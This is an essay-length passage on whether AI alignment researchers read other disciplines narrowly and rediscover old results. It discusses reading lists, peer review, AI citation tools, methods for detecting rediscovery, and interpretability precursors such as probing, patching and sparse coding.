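| Older papers | Some built on it, got poor results and moved on | Hardly any ever built on it |
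| Interviews | Researchers know the main ideas and can say why they don't apply | Researchers don't recognise the ideas |
| Reanalysis of published results | Correcting for problems known in the literature changes little | Some conclusions change |
| Trials with expert advice | Teams with an adviser do no better | Teams with an adviser do better |

Comparing papers that cite a literature with papers that don't would be easier than running a trial, but it could mislead. Careful researchers may both read more widely and run better experiments, so their papers would be better even if the extra reading contributed nothing. A trial avoids this problem by assigning advisers at random. For example, half the teams designing a test of deception could spend a day with a developmental psychologist, and the other half a day with an experienced machine-learning evaluator, so that both groups get equal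 help. Judges who don't know which teams had the psychologist would then rate the tests on how well they predict models' behaviour in new situations, giving no credit for mentioning psychology.

Reanalysis would take less work, and research on theory of mind is a good place to start. Someone could separately rescore the tasks in published evaluations that pool the Sally-Anne and ice cream van tasks, then count how many conclusions change. If a third of them did, psychologists would have a strong argument that not reading more closely had led AI researchers to wrong conclusions. If almost none did, the distinction between the two tasks would matter less for language models than for children, and ignoring it would have done little harm.

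## What narrows or widens what researchers read

Researchers may miss a useful literature because their courses leave it out, their reviewers never ask about it, or they search for a problem under a name that earlier writers didn't use. AI tools now do some of the searching and writing too. The effects of these tools are easier to study because an experimenter can give a model the same task that a person has already done.

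### Courses and reading lists

A reading list can narrow a field if newcomers assume it covers everything relevant. They cite the assigned works in their first papers, and some later write reading lists of their own. BlueDot Impact, which runs free introductory courses, has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and calls its courses the main entry point into the field. According to its *Technical AI Safety* page, alumni have gone on to fellowships such as MATS and to safety teams at the large laboratories. MATS wrote a reading list on strategy for fellows who should already have completed an introductory alignment course.

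The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is a good early list for comparison. The *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates it to December 2016. Two recent counterparts are MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the syllabus of a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and BlueDot's technical course.

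| Subject | *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* | MAIA | BlueDot Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI | Most of the 14 categories | Most weeks | All the main units |
| Probability, logic and game theory | Textbooks and courses, as background | No unit | No unit |
| Cognitive science | A category with eight works | No unit | No unit |
| Moral philosophy | A category of its own | No unit | No unit |
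| Law and policy | No category | One week, including tort law and export controls | No unit, but advice on policy fellowships |

The newer courses include less philosophy and cognitive science, but comparing them with CHAI's list exaggerates the change. That list was a reference work for future researchers and included whole textbooks, whereas BlueDot's course takes 30 hours and MAIA assigns no work outside its weekly meetings.

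Other disciplines weren't central in 2016 either. CHAI gave its top priority rating to more than twenty works. Most are about machine learning, and none is in the cognitive science or moral theory categories. A student short of time would have started with Andrew Ng's lecture notes on machine learning and might never have reached the philosopher Toby Ord's article on moral trade.

The clearer change is in where students meet ideas from outside the field. One such idea is that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. CHAI's list included Bostrom's article on it. The core readings in MAIA's *Week 4* begin with a page from an online question-and-answer site and a 2018 video. These may explain the idea better to a beginner, but a student who learns it this way has less reason to cite a philosopher or find out how other philosophers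 responded.

Reading lists also pass on their writers' habits, and they can leave out older or more distant work without anyone having dismissed it. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, written for a fellowship, openly favours the topics Redwood works on and the ideas its author and coworkers use regularly. Some guides to interpretability begin the subject's history in 2021 or 2022.

University courses vary more. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) describes one that concentrates on technical questions, especially measurement and scale. Stanford's *How to make a moral agent* assigns long extracts from moral philosophy, including Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*, and an optional article that disputes her kind of argument. Students can therefore read both sides of an ongoing disagreement among philosophers, which a one-page summary seldom conveys.

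Reading lists are hard to blame for narrow reading because courses also select their students. *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, an earlier syllabus by Ngo, aimed at people with a wide range of backgrounds. BlueDot's technical course now invites researchers with a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a nearby field. These researchers would probably cite mostly machine learning whatever the course assigned.

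A course with many cohorts could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning half of them to replace two technical sessions with two on economics or psychology. If participants from both halves cited those disciplines equally often in their papers two years later, the reading list would matter little.

### Reviewing and page limits

Reviewers can lower the share of outside references without asking an author to remove any. Suppose a draft cites 40 works, eight of them from outside computer science, and the reviewers ask for comparisons with ten recent machine-learning methods. Adding those ten citations lowers the outside share from 20% to 16%. The larger effect may come later, if the author prepares for the next round of reviews by reading only recent methods. AAAI's criterion on previous approaches could in principle lead reviewers to ask for older work in economics, but only if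 they know that work.

Page limits probably affect the discussion of outside work more than the number of references. Large machine-learning conferences generally don't count the reference list toward the limit, so adding a philosopher's work to it takes up none of the allowed pages. Explaining how the philosopher's argument bears on an experiment takes a paragraph, which an author who needs space for results will be tempted to cut. Page limits would then lead to papers that cite outside work widely but make little use of it.

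Some conferences publish their reviews, which makes it easy to test whether peer review narrows what papers cite. Someone could classify every work that reviewers ask authors to cite, then compare the first and final versions of each paper. If reviewers asked for works from other disciplines as often as authors already cited them, reviewing wouldn't explain a decline. Someone could also test the effect of page limits by comparing conference and journal papers by the same people. If the journal papers discussed other disciplines no more fully, page limits wouldn't explain a decline either.

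### Employment in laboratories

Researchers at AI companies often work on a model that will be out of date within a year, with colleagues who built the tools they use, so they have good reason to read recent work from their own company and its rivals. Older work, such as a 1970s paper on decision theory, is unlikely to be urgent.

The closest evidence is about research funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers and tend to cite recent work. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. If newcomers learn how to write from well-known papers, they learn disproportionately from authors with these citation habits.

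This evidence only moderately supports the claim that laboratory jobs narrow reading. Companies also fund people at universities, and researchers can prefer industry-funded papers without preferring computer science. Topic may also explain much of the preference, since companies pay for research on large models, where most of the relevant literature is recent and comes from companies.

A better test would follow alignment researchers who move from universities to laboratories and keep working on the same problem. If they cited less work from outside the field after the move, while colleagues who stayed showed no similar drop, that would suggest the job narrowed their reading. If they already cited less outside work than their colleagues before the move, the laboratories were probably hiring people who read less widely.

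### New names for old problems

Keyword searches find papers that use the searcher's words. When researchers coin a term for a problem, a search for it returns only work written since then, and newcomers may conclude that nobody studied the problem earlier. Each paper that uses the new term makes the older literature harder to find, because the next searcher has more recent results to get through first.

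The problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do has several names. CHAI's bibliography lists a 1964 paper by the engineer Rudolf Kalman on inverse optimal control, work by Ng and Stuart Russell on inverse reinforcement learning, and a 2009 psychology paper on "inverse planning". A search for "inverse reinforcement learning" wouldn't find Kalman's paper, which is decades older than the term.

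But CHAI's researchers knew of all three literatures and put them on the same list, so people who ask around can find old work despite a new name. Researchers can also search by describing a problem without the field's terms, or use software that matches meaning instead of words. To test whether vocabulary narrows reading, one could compare papers on the same problem that use only the new term with those that also use an old one. The comparison would need authors with similar training, because an engineer who writes "optimal control" probably learned the literature along with the phrase. If authors who knew the old name still ignored the work, something other than vocabulary would be the cause.

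### More to cite within the field

As the field grows, the share of citations going to outside work falls in two ways that call for different responses. Researchers may cite as many outside works as before but add more from their own field (dilution), or they may have less time for other disciplines and cite fewer outside works (crowding out).

The fall in natural language processing's outside share, from about 46% in 1990 to 17% in 2020, could reflect longer reference lists, fewer outside works cited, or both. If a typical list grew from 15 works to 40 over those years, it would contain about seven outside works at both dates, and longer lists would explain the whole decline. If lists only doubled, from 15 works to 30, the number of outside works would have fallen from about seven to five.

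The alignment literature has grown so fast that it seems likely to crowd out reading from other fields. Suppose, hypothetically, that a researcher can read 200 papers a year. If the number of essential alignment papers rises from 50 to 180, the number of other papers the researcher can read falls from 150 to 20. Researchers can respond to this growth by specializing, which leaves them fewer essential papers to read. Evidence against crowding out would be that papers in fast-growing subfields kept citing as many outside works as before.

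### AI tools for searching, proposing and writing

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the citations in papers from four AI conferences and asked language models to suggest references from memory. The suggestions resembled the papers' original references but were more skewed towards highly cited papers, even after allowing for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

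Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, ran a similar test with six models on 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025. They removed each sentence containing a citation and asked a model to write a replacement with the same number of references. The works the models suggested had up to about 4.5 times as many citations as the works people cited for the same purpose. The gap was much smaller when the purpose was to criticize a work or improve on it, and two models chose less-cited works than people did. But in these cases the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people's.

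Many of the references the models suggested may not exist. Liu and colleagues matched 86.7% of people's references to a database record, but only 39.5% to 81.9% of the models' references, depending on the model. The comparisons of age and popularity leave out the unmatched references.

Models that propose research ideas also stay close to familiar ground. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five methods and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Each attempt started from five related papers. In four of the methods the agent could search for more, and all five methods instructed the model to be novel. Tang and Yang then measured how far apart the ideas and human papers were in meaning:

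| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from other work in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

In 11 of 12 fields, AI ideas were less spread out than human papers. Mathematics was the exception, but even there the AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers. Access to more literature may help, since the one method without search produced the ideas closest to the starting papers, at 0.265. A more capable model didn't obviously help, since GPT-5.4 produced less varied ideas than the four smaller models. Its ideas scored 0.518 for variety, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers.

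The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. A human follow-on paper had to cite only one of the five starting papers, so it could more easily move to a different topic. An idea that combines five papers will also tend to lie between them, which reduces the spread of ideas even if the agent is inventive. The direction of the result is believable, but these measurements probably exaggerate the gap between agents and people who start from the same material.

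### Why strangers' papers can still be the usual papers

Another of Liu and colleagues' results seems to point the other way, because language models cited researchers further outside an author's own circle than people did. In a network linking researchers who had written papers together, people cited authors an average of 3.40 steps away from themselves, while the models' averages ranged from 3.65 to 3.89.

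People cite authors closer to them than the models do, mostly because they more often cite themselves and people they work with. Between 7% and 10% of people's citations went to their own work or a direct collaborator's, compared with at most 1.6% of the models'. If 8% of people's citations are about one step away in the network, the other 92% must average about 3.6 steps, close to GPT-5.1's average of 3.65. By this rough calculation, most of that model's extra distance comes from leaving out close colleagues. The network covers only part of the literature, since it connected the citing and cited authors for only 26.5% of people's citations and a smaller share of the models'.

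Researchers can therefore cite more work from outside their own circle while the field as a whole reads less widely. Suppose ten research groups each cite the same five famous papers, plus five little-known papers by their own colleagues. Together they cite 55 different papers. If a model replaces the colleagues' papers with another five famous papers, the same for every group, each group cites more strangers, but together they cite only ten papers.

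Social distance also differs from distance between disciplines. A machine-learning researcher may be five steps away from another machine-learning researcher and one step away from an economist down the corridor. Replacing the economist's paper with one by the other machine-learning researcher would increase the social distance but reduce the distance between disciplines. Liu and colleagues don't measure how often models suggest work from other disciplines, so their result is no reason to expect more economics in alignment papers.

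### What people who use AI cite

Experiments on the citations models suggest unaided may be a poor guide to what published papers cite, because authors can do their own searches and check or reject the suggestions. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who adopt language models for drafting cite more diverse earlier work, including books and younger, less-cited documents. This is nearly the opposite of what models suggest on their own. Perhaps authors use AI to find unfamiliar work and then apply their own judgement, or use it only to improve their prose.

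Another possibility is that people who read more broadly were more willing to adopt the tools. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* gives this some support. It followed 71,133 authors from 2023 to 2026 and estimated their AI use from the wording of their abstracts. Authors who consistently showed fewer signs of AI than expected cited older work from fewer subfields and more often returned to sources they had used before. They already did both before 2023, when few people could have been using such tools.

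Even so, the differences grew. By 2025–2026, authors whose abstracts showed fewer signs of AI drew on 0.71 fewer subfields than the others, more than twice the earlier gap. The average age of their references hardly changed, while the other group's fell from a pre-2023 average of 9.75 years to 9.01. AI tools may have caused some of this, or the two groups may work on subjects that were already developing at different speeds. We also can't tell from an abstract's wording who chose the references.

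In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) used economics working papers from 24 series to compare papers by the same author, which removes lasting differences between authors. The median age of references was 1.24 years lower in papers that disclosed AI use than in other papers by the same economist. The papers that disclosed AI use didn't have significantly longer reference lists.

Much of that difference arose because the papers that disclosed AI use were more often about AI, and research on AI tends to cite recent work. About 19% of them mentioned AI in the title or abstract, compared with 2.5% of the other papers. When papers that mentioned AI were excluded, the difference shrank to 0.54 years, with a standard error of 0.32, so it could be zero. Most disclosures also concerned tasks such as coding and data work. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI changes how economists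 choose what to cite, and it measures the age of references, not their disciplines.

Controlling for subject would be harder in alignment because nearly every alignment paper is about AI, so anyone repeating the comparison there would have to compare papers on the same narrow problem. A better study would give a search tool to some authors, chosen at random, and record which works they read as well as which they cite.

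If alignment researchers are reading less widely, existing studies make it doubtful that AI tools are a major cause. The narrowing in language processing research was well under way decades before these tools existed, and researchers who use them seem to cite somewhat more widely than those who don't. The greater risk is in research that AI agents carry out with little supervision, because nobody corrects their preference for famous papers and familiar ideas.

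### Programmes that bring in other disciplines

Funders and fellowships can widen what researchers read by recruiting people who already know another literature. For this to work, an economist, for example, must apply, get the place, keep using economics while working on alignment, and persuade co-authors and reviewers that the economics belongs in the paper.

The Alignment Project's 60 funded projects show that the early links can hold, but they don't show what the grant holders go on to cite. Even if everything went well, the effect on the average paper would be modest. If each project produced two papers with 40% of their references from outside computer science, and these joined 1,000 other papers with an outside share of 17%, the overall share would rise to 19.5%. But the average is a poor way to judge such programmes, since one economist who recognizes a known problem could save many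 machine-learning researchers from working on it again.

A funder could measure how grants affect reading by comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. Both groups wanted to work on alignment and had similar proposals, so a later difference in the work they cite would be fairly good evidence of the grant's effect.

Joint workshops cost less but probably widen reading less, unless they lead people to write together. People tend to cite those close to them, especially for support. In Liu and colleagues' data, 9.8% of supporting citations went to the citing researchers' own work or a direct collaborator's, compared with 7.3% of citations that criticized or contrasted with earlier work. An alignment researcher who writes a paper with an economist therefore has easy access to the economist's literature, while one who only hears the economist give a talk may remember the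 idea but not the reference.

New co-authorships between disciplines would be a better early measure of a workshop's success than attendance. Organizers could also check whether participants cite each other's disciplines in papers they later write separately. If citations to each other's disciplines appear only in the joint papers, the workshop has produced collaboration but may not have changed what participants read.

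## How rediscovery is defined and detected

*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a clear case of rediscovery (unknowingly publishing an old result as new) in mathematics. A paper posted to arXiv in 2016 was withdrawn by its author because Hardy and Littlewood had proved its result in about 1928. Cases in alignment are harder to judge, because the two papers usually use different words and nobody withdraws the later one.

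### A test for a pair of results

A coder, meaning someone who classifies pairs of papers by fixed rules, should compare single results and not whole papers. The withdrawn paper also contained a second result, which it credited to earlier work. Porto's search software found that earlier work and missed Hardy and Littlewood, and a coder who compared whole papers could make the same mistake. For each pair of results, the coder would answer five questions:

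1. Are the results the same once the coder has written out the assumptions and conclusion of each in plain words? Porto's software sorts pairs into equivalent, generalization, specialization and different. Only equivalent results count as the same.
2. Was the earlier result public at least a year before the first version of the later one?
3. Does the later paper cite the earlier one, or a textbook or review that reports its result?
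4. Does anything else suggest that the later authors knew of it, such as their previous papers, a talk or a comment under a forum post?
5. Does the later paper add anything substantial, such as a weaker assumption or the first experiment?

The pair is a rediscovery if the answers are yes, yes, no, no and no. Other answers lead to other verdicts:

| Verdict | What the coder finds |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous discovery | The results are the same, and independent teams published them less than a year apart |
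| Import | The later paper cites the earlier result as its source |
| Uncited borrowing | The later paper doesn't cite the result, but its authors knew of it |
| Extension | The later result includes the earlier one and adds something substantial |
| Renaming | Putting the older term back turns the later claim into the earlier one |

Renaming can occur alongside the other verdicts. People who import an idea may give it a new name, and people who rediscover one usually do, since they don't know the old name. A new name is therefore poor evidence that someone didn't know the earlier work.

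A missing citation is weak evidence of rediscovery, because papers with similar passages rarely cite each other. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, searched more than 26,000 papers for passages that resemble work from the previous five years. Only 5.3% of the matching pairs of papers had a citation link. A language model classified 614 pairs as stating essentially the same proposition, but many of these may be background facts that neither paper presents as a discovery.

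Ignorance of the earlier work is the hardest condition to establish. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined mathematics produced by OpenAI's AI and found a manuscript that never mentions a closely related work by Cheverry and Ibrahim, although the summary of the AI's reasoning cites it six times. Human authors seldom leave such a record, so a coder can report finding no sign that they knew of the earlier work, and should ask them where possible.

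The last question requires a specialist in the older field, who could judge whether a journal in that field would publish the addition by itself. An experiment showing that a known theorem about incentives holds for language models might well be publishable, but a new example of the theorem probably wouldn't be.

### How common independent discovery is

The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", made independently by several people, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Merton (1963) argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that others later made again. Under the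 test above, these later discoveries would not be rediscoveries, because the earlier results weren't public, and neither would later discoveries of any result that MIRI withheld.

Merton listed 264 multiple discoveries taken from histories of science. *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (Bikard, 2013) recounts the objections to such lists. Schmookler pointed out that several inventors had built electric telegraphs of different designs. Patinkin asked whether the supposed co-discoverers of an economic theory had meant to propose it or had only touched on it while arguing for something else. Patinkin's objection also applies to alignment, because an economist's passing remark may look like a precursor to an alignment result only to readers who already know that result.

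Derek de Solla Price offered a model of how multiples arise, in which 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples. With an average of $\lambda = 1$ hand per apple, the probability that $k$ hands land on a given apple follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

Nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and more than one person reaches for each of the other 264. Price thought this distribution fitted Merton's list. But the untouched apples correspond to discoveries that nobody makes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that discoveries are inevitable.

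*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the model on 12,564 influential papers and found more discoveries with many discoverers than the model predicts. That would happen if some problems attract far more people than others. The study counted papers as the same discovery if later work cited them in place of the same older paper. Two papers with quite different results can make the same older one obsolete, so this method probably overstates how often discoveries repeat.

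Estimates for ordinary research are much lower than Merton's view suggests. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collected several:

| Evidence | What counts as a repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of scientists, 1966 | Someone else publishes first during a project | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams work on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduce the same term in one year | 5.6% |
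| US patents, about 1996–2012 | Applicants dispute who invented something first | 0.02% |

The 5.6% is probably too high, because it includes authors who used their own new term in two papers. Clancy considers 2–3% plausible for academic work. If the chance that someone else publishes a given idea is $p$ each year, the chance that nobody does in 20 years is $(1-p)^{20}$. This is 54–67% for a $p$ of 2–3%. A $p$ of 10% might be realistic for an idea that many people can see is important, and the chance would then be 12%.

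These rates come from races, in which neither team could have read the other's paper. Rediscovery of published work is harder to measure because people who find the earlier publication usually drop the project. The nearest figure comes from patents. Examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of US patents when rejecting later applications as not new, and Clancy estimates that inventors reinvented at most 8% within a decade. Some of those applicants may have copied the earlier patent.

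Isolation between two communities doesn't necessarily lead them to repeat each other's work. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when scientists were cut off from journals published on the other side. The subjects of their papers then diverged. In such cases isolation does harm because people lack results they could have used. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had worked extensively on similar problems.

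### Papers that others cite as twins

Bikard's detection method relies on the way scientists share out credit. When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to cite both papers side by side. Bikard looked for such pairs in four steps:

1. List every pair of works cited together by at least one of 42,106 articles from 15 leading journals. There were about 17 million pairs.
2. Drop pairs that share an author or appeared more than one calendar year apart, and pairs in which either work had fewer than five citations. This left 449,417.
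3. Keep pairs for which more than half of the articles that cite either work cite both. This left 2,320.
4. Check the text of the citing articles, which was possible for 1,825 pairs, and keep those always cited next to each other. This left 720.

The measure in the third step is the Jaccard index. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of articles that cite each work, it is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

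The 720 pairs look convincing, with an average of only 1.8 months between publications. Bikard interviewed ten of the discoverers, and nine mentioned the other team's paper without prompting. The tenth accused the other team of stealing the idea. A stolen idea would be a false positive, because teams can share credit without having worked independently. In other pairs, the teams had used different animals, or one had misinterpreted its results.

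The strict threshold also excludes real twins. Bikard took the idea from Susan Cozzens's study of the opiate receptor, which four teams discovered. Only 47% of the articles that cited any of the teams cited more than one, so this discovery would probably have failed the third step. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) describes a later version of the method. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the dataset for this version has 10,927 pairs and four measures of similarity, which let users set their own threshold.

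The method is unsuitable for rediscovery at any threshold. Its limit of one calendar year rules out a precursor from the 1970s, and removing the limit wouldn't help much. Suppose 2,000 articles cite an old economics paper and 100 cite an alignment paper with the same result. Even if all 100 also cited the economics paper, the index would be 100/2,000, or 5%. If nobody has noticed the resemblance, the index is likely to be 0.

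### Positions in the citation network

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, use the whole network of citations, so two papers can match even if few articles cite both. Their program starts at a paper, moves to one of its references, then to one of that work's references, and so on. From many such walks it learns two lists of numbers, or vectors, for each paper. The past vector $p$ represents the work a paper builds on, and the future vector $f$ represents the work that builds on it. The model's probability that a walk soon reaches paper $j$ after paper $i$ is

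$$P(i \to j) = \frac{e^{p_i \cdot f_j}}{\sum_k e^{p_i \cdot f_k}}$$

Training adjusts the vectors so that papers the walks connect get high probabilities. As a result, papers that later researchers build on in similar ways have similar future vectors.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 332,518 physics papers and picked out the 18,417 same-year pairs with the closest future vectors. They checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and counted 64 (80%) as simultaneous discoveries. But in 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, which leaves 34 (43% of the 80) that involved independent discoveries. These 34 papers mention their counterparts, so physicists already knew about the overlap. The method may do better or worse on the thousands of less-cited pairs, which nobody has checked.

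It misses the same cases as Bikard's method. For example, control engineers might have published a theorem in 1975 that alignment researchers prove again in 2025, without either literature ever citing the other. No walk would lead from one paper to the other, and no later work would build on both, so nothing in training would make their vectors similar. A precursor that nobody cites has no usable future vector. These pairs matter most here because researchers are most likely to overlook a result in a literature that nobody around them refers to.

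### Descriptions without the field's vocabulary

Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, compares papers by their calculations rather than their citations. A language model describes each paper's calculation without naming its field or any standard method. It describes PageRank, for example, as a random walk on a weighted graph. The model also adds seven labels for features such as the kind of data and problem. Ordinary text-matching software then ranks pairs of papers from different fields by how similar their descriptions are.

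Kulikowski tested this on 109 papers covering 18 families of methods. Of the 5,812 pairs of papers from different fields, 210 shared a method family and counted as true. Kulikowski scored the ranking by average precision, which is calculated by going down the ranking, noting at each true pair what fraction of the pairs so far are true, and averaging those fractions. If the only two true pairs are in first and fourth place, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

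| Text compared | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | About 0.04 |
| Abstract | 0.222 |
| Description without field or method names | 0.513 |
| The same description plus labels | 0.557 |

The gain from the labels is small enough to be due to chance. Removing the field's words may also matter less than the table suggests. In a separate test with another language model, descriptions scored 0.314 with those words and 0.352 without them, so most of the improvement over abstracts came from describing the calculation rather than from removing the words.

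SPECTER, the model trained on citation networks, scored 0.095 on abstracts, less than half the score of plain word matching, because most citations stay within a field. It scored 0.334 when given Kulikowski's descriptions and labels instead of abstracts.

The method produces many false positives outside the test set. Kulikowski ranked pairs from a larger collection of 501 papers and excluded pairs in which both papers came from the test set. Three language models acting as judges accepted eight of the top 30 pairs and none of 30 random ones. Many rejected pairs shared a general approach but not a calculation. On the original 109 papers, keeping only pairs that agreed on four of the labels raised the share of kept pairs that were true from 18% to 94%, but it lowered the share of all true pairs found from 87% to 15%.

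Even a correct match may not be a rediscovery. Two papers can use the same well-known method for different purposes, and their authors may know where it came from. The matching procedure also skips papers without an identifiable calculation, which would exclude many of alignment's conceptual arguments. It works best for finding candidates for a person to check. Kulikowski checked one match, between a specialised drug-dosing program and a general statistical method, by running the general method on the program's example data. The two estimates of how fast patients clear the drug differed by 2.5%.

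### Precursors missing from the databases

A method can find a precursor only if it is in the collection being searched. Porto gathered 26 mathematics papers that their authors had withdrawn because the result was already known. Such withdrawals are good evidence of rediscovery, since authors have little reason to give up credit falsely. Twelve named the earlier work, most of it from before 1991. Porto searched for the earlier work in all twelve cases, using two databases that together hold about 17 million mathematical statements, and found none of it.

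The software also made two kinds of error that any similar search should guard against. It matched a 2012 paper to a supposed precursor from 2018, and it matched three of seven papers to themselves. Checking dates and excluding the paper being tested fixed both problems.

A search for alignment's precursors would face the same gap, since much of the relevant economics and control theory is decades old and some of it appeared only in books. Starting from the older work would therefore make sense. Specialists could list the main results in their field's textbooks, a language model could describe each result without the field's vocabulary, and software could rank alignment results by their similarity to each description. Coders would then apply the five questions to the closest matches. If about eight in 30 pairs had the same mathematical content, as in Kulikowski's larger collection, and a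 quarter of those passed the remaining questions, the coders would find about two rediscoveries for every 30 pairs they read.

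## Alignment results and the earlier work they resemble

The most detailed accusations of rediscovery in alignment concern interpretability. Work on human preferences, proxy objectives and debate between AI systems also closely resembles older research. Few of these cases count as plain rediscoveries under the five-question test. More often, the later researchers knew the earlier work but credited it poorly, or proved something different.

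### Two communities studying language models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups of researchers who studied the insides of language models with similar methods but little contact with each other. The older group, from natural language processing, was analysing what networks learn about grammar by 2016. It held its first dedicated workshop in 2018 and had its own track at the field's main conference in 2020.

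The newer group took its name from "mechanistic interpretability", a term Chris Olah coined in 2020 for work on image models. Most people who interpreted such models at the time used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a prediction. Olah wanted a name for the more ambitious goal of tracing the computation through the neurons and their connections, which was new in computer vision. In 2021 the group turned to language models, where the older group had been pursuing much the same goal for about five years.

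Language-processing researchers and the newcomers had few chances to read each other's work. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of theirs on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language-processing researchers didn't know that the newcomers' community was growing.

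When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, members of the older group complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the 2018 workshop, called one paper important but wrote that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in the older tradition, agree that the newcomers often reinvent methods and rediscover findings. The two document the earlier methods thoroughly, but they don't count the cases or report what the later authors had read.

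### Probing, patching and sparse coding

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. If it can distinguish nouns from verbs using the activations alone, the activations must contain that information. Language researchers made probes popular from about 2015, but soon found that some seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Alignment researchers now use probes to look for signs of truth or dishonesty, and they face the same problem.

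In the Alignment Forum post *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Stephen Casper discusses a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 for predicting from a model's activations, without labelled examples, when it will say something dishonest. They called it "contrast consistent search". Casper would call it contrastive probing, and he complains that the paper doesn't discuss the probing literature, although other researchers had already trained probes without labels. But Burns and colleagues did call their classifier a probe, so they evidently knew the general method. Their method is most fairly described as an extension of earlier probing work under a new name, and the paper gives that work too little credit.

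Activation patching was instead borrowed from earlier work, but a popular guide credited the wrong paper. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the first input asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and the second asks the same about the Colosseum. If copying an activation from the first run makes the model answer "Paris" to the second question, that activation probably carries the location. The guide, by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited the technique to a 2022 paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, by Jesse Vig and colleagues and by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Anyone who relied on the guide would have cited the 2022 paper and might never have found the earlier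 ones.

Sparse coding is the clearest import. Its aim is to describe data as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. A common way to write the problem is

$$\min_{D,\,f}\ \lVert x - Df \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the data, the columns of $D$ are the dictionary items, and $f$ records how much of each item to use. The last term penalizes large weights, so most of them end up at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied the idea to natural images in 1996, and language researchers were using it on word representations by 2018. Interpretability researchers now apply it to the activations of language models. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to calculate $f$ directly instead of searching for it separately for each input.

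Anthropic's 2023 report on sparse autoencoders has the older term, "dictionary learning", in its title. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work on dictionary learning. Researchers have extended that work substantially by using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. If the older literature has been underused here, it isn't because nobody knew it existed.

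### Superposition and the replies to Casper

Casper's longest example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Olah and colleagues called these neurons "polysemantic" in 2020 and used "superposition" for the way a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Other machine-learning researchers had studied a similar problem as "entanglement" since at least 2012. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used "polysemous" and "superposition" in 2016 to describe the representations of words with several meanings.

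According to Casper, the 2020 article mentioned the literature on entanglement without citing any of it, while a 2022 paper from the same community discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. If the 2020 article's authors knew that literature, as Casper believes, they renamed existing ideas and borrowed them without citation. This may still have done as much harm as a rediscovery. Casper thinks the new terms cut a generation of researchers off from useful methods, which is plausible, but the post doesn't identify a project that failed or took longer for this reason.

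Casper makes a similar point about a 2022 proposal to make neurons easier to interpret by having those in the same layer compete. AlexNet, the image model that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, already used a form of this competition, though using it for interpretability may have been new.

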